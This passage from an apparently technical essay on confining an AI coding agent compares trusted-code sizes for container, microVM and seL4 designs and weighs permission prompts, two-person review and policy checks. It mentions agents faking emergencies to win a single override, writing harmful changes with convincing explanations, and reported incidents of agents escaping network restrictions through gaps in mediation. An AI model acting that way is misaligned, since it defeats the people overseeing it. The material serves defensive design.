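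If nearly all the requests were harmless, users were right to approve nearly all of them, so the 93% approval rate is not an error rate. To measure how well its own engineers review requests, the firm would have to mix in some that should be refused but cannot do real damage, and count how many the engineers refuse.

Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox in which Claude Code can read files and write inside the project folder without asking, but has no network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. The user's judgement no longer has to be trusted for the actions the sandbox handles. Auto mode, added later, also reduces requests, but only by trusting a language model's judgement instead of the user's.

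Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking permission roughly twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to watch for signs that the work is going wrong instead of judging each step. This may be a better use of attention, but it works only if the user notices a problem before it does damage. Watching this way also becomes harder with several agents, or with commands too complicated to follow.

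Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore gave the product a fixed boundary that administrators control instead of relying on users' approval. The firm could likewise ask each of its own reviewers only about things that reviewer can judge.

### Policy authors, administrators and key holders

A policy author may write a rule that differs from what the managers meant, and no proof of the gate will reveal the mistake. A second person should therefore check the rules against the managers' instructions, preferably by working through examples of what the gate would allow and refuse.

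Administrators are harder to limit because anyone who can replace the gate can bypass its rules. The firm can replace their permanent access with access they must request for each task and a colleague must approve. It can also record their work in a log they cannot change, which would make damage harder to hide but would not prevent it.

For the most important keys, the firm can require several people to sign. As with the log's witnesses, requiring more signatures makes a bad release harder to approve, but it also means fewer absences are enough to block every release. A firm would probably accept such delays for a new version of the gate, but not for the stop button, which any one person should be able to press.

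### The limits of two-person rules

A two-person rule helps only if two people are involved. Code review used to involve a human author and a human reviewer, so a harmful change needed a dishonest author and a reviewer who missed it. When an agent is the author, the same rule leaves only one person involved before the change is merged into the main branch. The firm would need a second reviewer to restore the protection it had before.

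A second reviewer may also make the first less careful. Suppose an engineer working alone misses 30% of harmful changes. If two engineers rely on each other and their miss rates each rise to 55%, about 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of harmful changes will get past both, even if their mistakes are independent, so the second review adds no protection. The firm can reduce this effect by having each engineer record a decision before seeing the other's.

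One false statement may also mislead both reviewers if they read a summary that the agent wrote or use the same faulty review screen. They should see the exact change, on separate devices. Cankaya suggests choosing inspection teams from diverse backgrounds so that the members watch each other, which also makes it harder to corrupt or persuade everyone in the same way.

A rule requiring approval from two people depends on their accounts as well as on the people themselves. An administrator who can create accounts or reset passwords could supply both approvals, so the rule has to cover account changes too. Many organisations also let one person override the rule in an emergency. An agent that can cause an emergency, or convince an engineer that there is one, then has to deceive only the person who can override the rule.

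## Adding up the smallest trusted base

Hardware and people stay in the trusted base whatever the firm does, but the amount of software in it depends heavily on the design. Suppose the firm compares three ways to run its coding agent:

- **Containers.** The agent runs in a container on a Linux server. The gate, the egress proxy, the credential broker and the log run on the same server, outside the container.
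- **MicroVMs.** The agent runs in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The same control programs run on the Linux host, and the agent can reach the outside only through them.
- **seL4.** The agent runs in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4, because it needs ordinary compilers. The gate, proxy, broker and log have compartments of their own, and the connections between them are fixed before the system starts.

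The scaffold runs inside the sandbox in all three designs, so the firm doesn't have to trust it.

### Counting the code

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a working system much like the microVM design. The system controls an agent's commands, network connections, use of secrets and changes to a repository, and has about 25,600 lines of Go. That count includes a program inside the virtual machine that nobody has to trust and leaves out the separate signer that makes and signs each decision, but it is still a reasonable estimate of the size of the firm's gate, proxy and broker. For the log, a comparable program is the ledger that Abdollahi and colleagues built, which has 1,731 lines.

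The Linux kernel is much larger, with about 43.2 million lines across all its files in version 7.2. The technology writer sk checked this count with four tools in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The microVM design also needs Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) explains that Firecracker runs only on a Linux host that supports KVM, the kernel's own virtual machine software.

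The seL4 kernel has at most 12,000 lines, but it has no drivers or network code. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, give the size of every component in a payment terminal built on LionsOS, which makes it possible to estimate what the firm would need:

1. The terminal's drivers, and the components that share devices between programs, have 2,112 lines. Removing 668 lines for a card reader's connection leaves 1,444.
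2. Small supporting libraries add 930 lines, again without the card reader's share.
3. The terminal keeps its files on another computer, so it has no storage driver. An allowance of 1,000 lines for one brings the total to 3,374.
4. The network stack, lwIP, has 16,280 lines, and a library that makes it easier to use has 848. Together they add 17,128.

Heiser and colleagues leave the network stack out of their trusted total of about 3,100 lines. Each program has a private copy, so a bug in the stack can harm only the program that uses it. Leaving it out is correct for isolation, but the firm's proxy is one of those programs. An attacker who took over the proxy through a bug in its network stack could release the firm's source code, so the proxy's copy belongs in the trusted base.

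| Part | Containers | MicroVMs | seL4 | Can engineers prove it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 43,200,000 | 43,200,000 | 12,000 | Linux: not in practice; seL4: mostly proved |
| Firecracker | – | 50,000 | – | provable, at high cost |
| Drivers and device sharing | in the kernel | in the kernel | 3,400 | provable with known methods |
| Network stack | in the kernel | in the kernel | 17,100 | provable, at high cost |
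| Gate, proxy and broker | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25,600 | provable with known methods |
| Log | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 | provable with known methods |
| **Total** | **43,227,300** | **43,277,300** | **59,800** | |

The seL4 total is about 1/720 the size of the others. A little under a fifth of it already has a proof, setting aside the kernel's assembly and start-up code, which leaves 47,800 lines to verify. Heiser and colleagues put the cost of seL4's original verification at $350 a line. At that rate, the remaining proofs would cost about $17 million. The cost could be higher if the components are hard to separate, or much lower if AI models write most of the proofs. Few firms would pay this for one coding agent, but a supplier could spread the cost over many customers.

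Linux would be much harder to verify. Even if the firm's server used only one in twenty lines of the source, its kernel would have 2.16 million lines, about 250 times as many as the first seL4 proof covered. Heiser's rule is that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a proof would take around 700,000 person-years. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that the specification grows in proportion to the code and that nobody can divide the work into modules. AI could reduce the effort enormously, but nobody has written a specification of Linux, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports that the source grows by around 400,000 lines every two months.

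### How uncertain the totals are

Most of the Linux source is for hardware that the firm doesn't own. If the server uses one line in twenty, the container design has about 2.2 million trusted lines, which is 37 times the seL4 total rather than 720 times.

None of the totals includes an encryption library or the runtime for a language such as Go. If these added 100,000 lines, the seL4 total would rise to about 160,000 and the container total to about 2.3 million, still 14 times as much. The order of the designs by size therefore would not change, but the ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 720.

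Several other trusted parts don't fit a line count of the running system:

| Part | Where it matters | Can engineers prove it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | all designs | sometimes avoidable, by a proof about the compiled program |
| Tools that turn the policy into a running system | all designs | provable; work on seL4's set-up code has begun |
| The policy's agreement with what the firm meant | all designs | no |
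| Processor and firmware | all designs | in part |
| Monitor | screening | no |
| Reviewers and administrators | all designs | no |

Leaving out the compiler seriously understates the total for the seL4 design. The configuration the firm needs has no proof for its compiled binary, so the firm would have to trust GCC, which is several times as large as everything it compiled. The Linux designs depend on compilers too, but counting them hardly changes the total.

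Hardware could also make the estimate wrong. If nobody had written a small driver for the firm's network controller, the firm would have to run the Linux driver in a separate virtual machine. The driver could not read traffic the proxy had encrypted, but it could interrupt the connection.

### Why published comparisons disagree

By this tally, the microVM design has a slightly larger trusted base than the container design, because it adds Firecracker and removes only the container setup software, which the table doesn't count. *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, by Unikraft, which sells virtual machine software, gives a very different comparison, with about 250,000 trusted lines for a virtual machine and 40 million for a container. The 250,000 lines include a hypervisor such as KVM but not the rest of the Linux kernel that KVM runs in, where a flaw could still break the isolation.

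Edera, which sells a product based on the Xen hypervisor, counts only compiled lines and includes the drivers and the guest operating system. By this count, Xen has 66% less trusted code than KVM. Including the guest makes sense for a customer who wants to protect the program inside the virtual machine. The firm using the control protocol wants protection from that program, so the guest isn't part of its trusted base.

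Moving the gate into its own virtual machine doesn't remove Linux from the trusted base either. Abdollahi and colleagues put the gate in a second virtual machine that the processor protects from the host, adding about 9,500 lines of their own to the trusted programs and firmware. The host's kernel no longer has to be trusted to enforce the policy, but the second machine's own Linux kernel does. The agent can reach that kernel only through two simple devices, one for files and one for network connections, so the main gain is again a smaller attack surface.

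### A different answer for each property

Linux is trusted for all five of the firm's properties, so each of them rests on more than 43 million lines of source in the container and microVM designs. In the seL4 design the amount varies:

| Property | Trusted control parts | Lines in the seL4 design | Trusted parts beyond proof, besides administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | stop switch, supervisor | 13,200 | none, if the agent cannot run elsewhere |
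| Recording | gate, proxy, broker, log | 59,800 | none |
| Approval | gate, proxy, broker, review screen | 58,100 | authors of the rules |
| Secrecy | proxy, broker | 58,100 | authors of the rules, model provider, reviewers |
| Screening | gate, proxy, broker, log, review screen | 59,800 | authors of the rules, monitor, reviewers |

The last four line counts are somewhat high because each includes all 25,600 lines of the gate, proxy and broker, even where a property needs only some of these components.

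Stopping the agent requires trusting the least code. The firm could wire a button to the computer's serial port, and a small supervisor program could halt the agent when somebody presses it. Besides the supervisor, this relies on the kernel, the serial and timer drivers and a few supporting parts, about 13,200 lines in all. A switch that cut the power to the whole server would need no software in any of the designs, though it would also stop everything else on the server. Neither switch would stop a job that the proxy had let the agent start on somebody else's computer.

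Recording and confinement (the rule that nothing leaves the sandbox except through the gate or the proxy) can rest on about 60,000 lines of code, nearly all of them proved or provable. Neither requires judging whether an action is good. Like Ghosh's system, the firm's design would record what crosses the boundary but not every program that the agent starts inside its virtual machine. The firm could therefore promise a complete record only of the agent's outside effects.

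When an engineer has to approve an action, the review screen depends on the operating system and browser of the engineer's laptop. These add tens of millions of lines of code to the trusted base, which would cancel most of the saving from seL4. The small base is realistic for actions that the gate approves by rule. For the others, the firm needs either a separate, simple device that displays the action to be approved, or approvals from two engineers on different kinds of computer.

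Secrecy also depends on the model provider and the reviewers, who are allowed to read the source code. The seL4 kernel can limit where the agent sends the code, but not what the provider and reviewers do with it. To avoid relying on the provider, the firm could run the model on its own computers. It would then need an accelerator chip and its driver, and would have to check that neither gave the code another way out.

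Screening cannot be reduced to provable code, because only a monitor or a person can flag a harmful change that breaks no rule. The firm could remove both the monitor and the reviewer by merging only changes it can prove harmless, but an agent limited to such changes would do very little of its intended work.

### Whether line counts measure risk

The tally shows why critics object to line counts. It ranks the microVM design below the container design, although an agent in a microVM has to get through an extra barrier. A low count can also make a system look safer than it is. In Anthropic's products, the mature hypervisors held while a much newer proxy failed, and Heiser points to critical flaws in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on small kernels.

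Heiser also quotes an old rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, the unproved part of the seL4 design would have 48 to 143 bugs, and a Linux kernel of 2.16 million lines would have 2,200 to 6,500. But one of the bugs in the seL4 design might be in the code that compares network addresses, where it would matter more than a hundred bugs in a driver that the agent cannot reach.

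So the totals are better read as evidence of how much work it would take to examine the whole base than as forecasts of how often each design will fail. Anderson wanted the mechanism small to limit that work. An engineer can review 1,700 lines of logging code in a few days and perhaps prove it correct in a few months, but no team can do the same for Linux.

The firm should also count the ways a hostile agent can reach trusted code. Ghosh's virtual machine has three channels to the host, and the host treats everything that arrives on them as hostile. By comparison, *Firecracker* (2020) reports that KVM with QEMU needs up to 270 different system calls from the host's kernel. A design with few, simple channels is easier to test thoroughly, even if the code behind them is large. It still needs that testing, since Ghosh's tests of the three channels with random inputs produced nine findings, all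 since fixed.

AI makes unnecessary trusted code riskier to keep. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws, excess attack surface becomes that much more of a liability. Nobody has measured the multiplier, but AI does seem to increase the risk. The essay adds that a small program gives no protection if an attacker can replace it with a lookalike, so the firm also has to verify which program is running.

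### Whether the complexity moves into the policy

A small kernel leaves many decisions to the people who configure it. For Alhindi's payments team, the report listing every capability in the system is 60,207 lines long, slightly more than all the code in the seL4 tally. A critic could say that the design replaces a large kernel with a large policy that nobody will read.

Heiser and colleagues concede something similar about LionsOS. Its components are simple, but they must signal each other at the right moments, and attempts to avoid unnecessary signals can leave two components waiting for each other forever. The researchers use a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events, to prove that such deadlocks cannot happen.

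The same approach works for the capability report, which a program already reads for Alhindi's team check. The firm could also write a small independent program to confirm that every capability in the report follows from a line in the administrator's short policy file. The generator would then be outside the trusted base for this purpose, much as the author of a Lean proof is.

Linux systems have this complexity too, but no single file lists it. Alhindi observes that most agents' permissions are spread across tokens, mounted files, network rules and framework code. A 60,207-line report is therefore better than no report, provided a program checks it.

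Policies in LionsOS are smaller because each is written for a particular use. Heiser and colleagues contrast this with Linux's scheduler, which decides which program runs next. The scheduler has to suit every kind of computer, and it grew from around 11,000 lines of code in 2011 to more than 30,000. A firm with one coding agent could use a much simpler rule, but somebody would have to rewrite it when the firm's needs changed.

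The objection does hold for the policy's meaning, however, because no checker can confirm that the policy file matches what the managers wanted. Sistla and colleagues had to refine Tether's rules repeatedly, with a language model's help, and a smaller kernel doesn't make that work easier.

### Whether a capable model will defeat any limit

The most general objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this seriously and answers it with the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents got past their network restrictions. The paper argues that the protections failed because they broke established principles:

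- The shared package service made outside requests that no policy check had approved, so mediation was incomplete.
- Agents that were supposed to be isolated could exchange information through the same service, so the designers had not controlled where information could flow.
- Access meant for fetching packages also gave the agents much wider access to the internet, which violated least privilege.

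Ghosh cites another OpenAI report, from September 2026, of a failure of complete mediation, in which an agent reached an outside service by a route its network filter did not cover.

This reply shows that the known failures don't prove containment impossible, but the next system could still repeat them, since it is easier to name the broken principle after an incident than to find every gap beforehand. The paper says that such systems are difficult to build, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services. It also gives a reason to expect progress. If enforcement works correctly, a stricter policy still forbids everything the old one did. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will still avoid everything it avoided before.

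The objection is much stronger against some of the three designs than others. A kernel with tens of millions of unproved lines almost certainly contains flaws, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. A proof covers every sequence of requests that any program could make, so greater ability doesn't help an agent against the proved part of seL4. The agent would have to look for a false assumption about the hardware, a bug in the network code or a mistake in the proxy's rules. Engineers can list these possible weak points and work through them, and capable models can help.

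An agent that cannot break out can still write a harmful change with a convincing explanation. More capable models will probably be better at this, and the monitor and the reviewer will have to judge such changes however small the kernel is.
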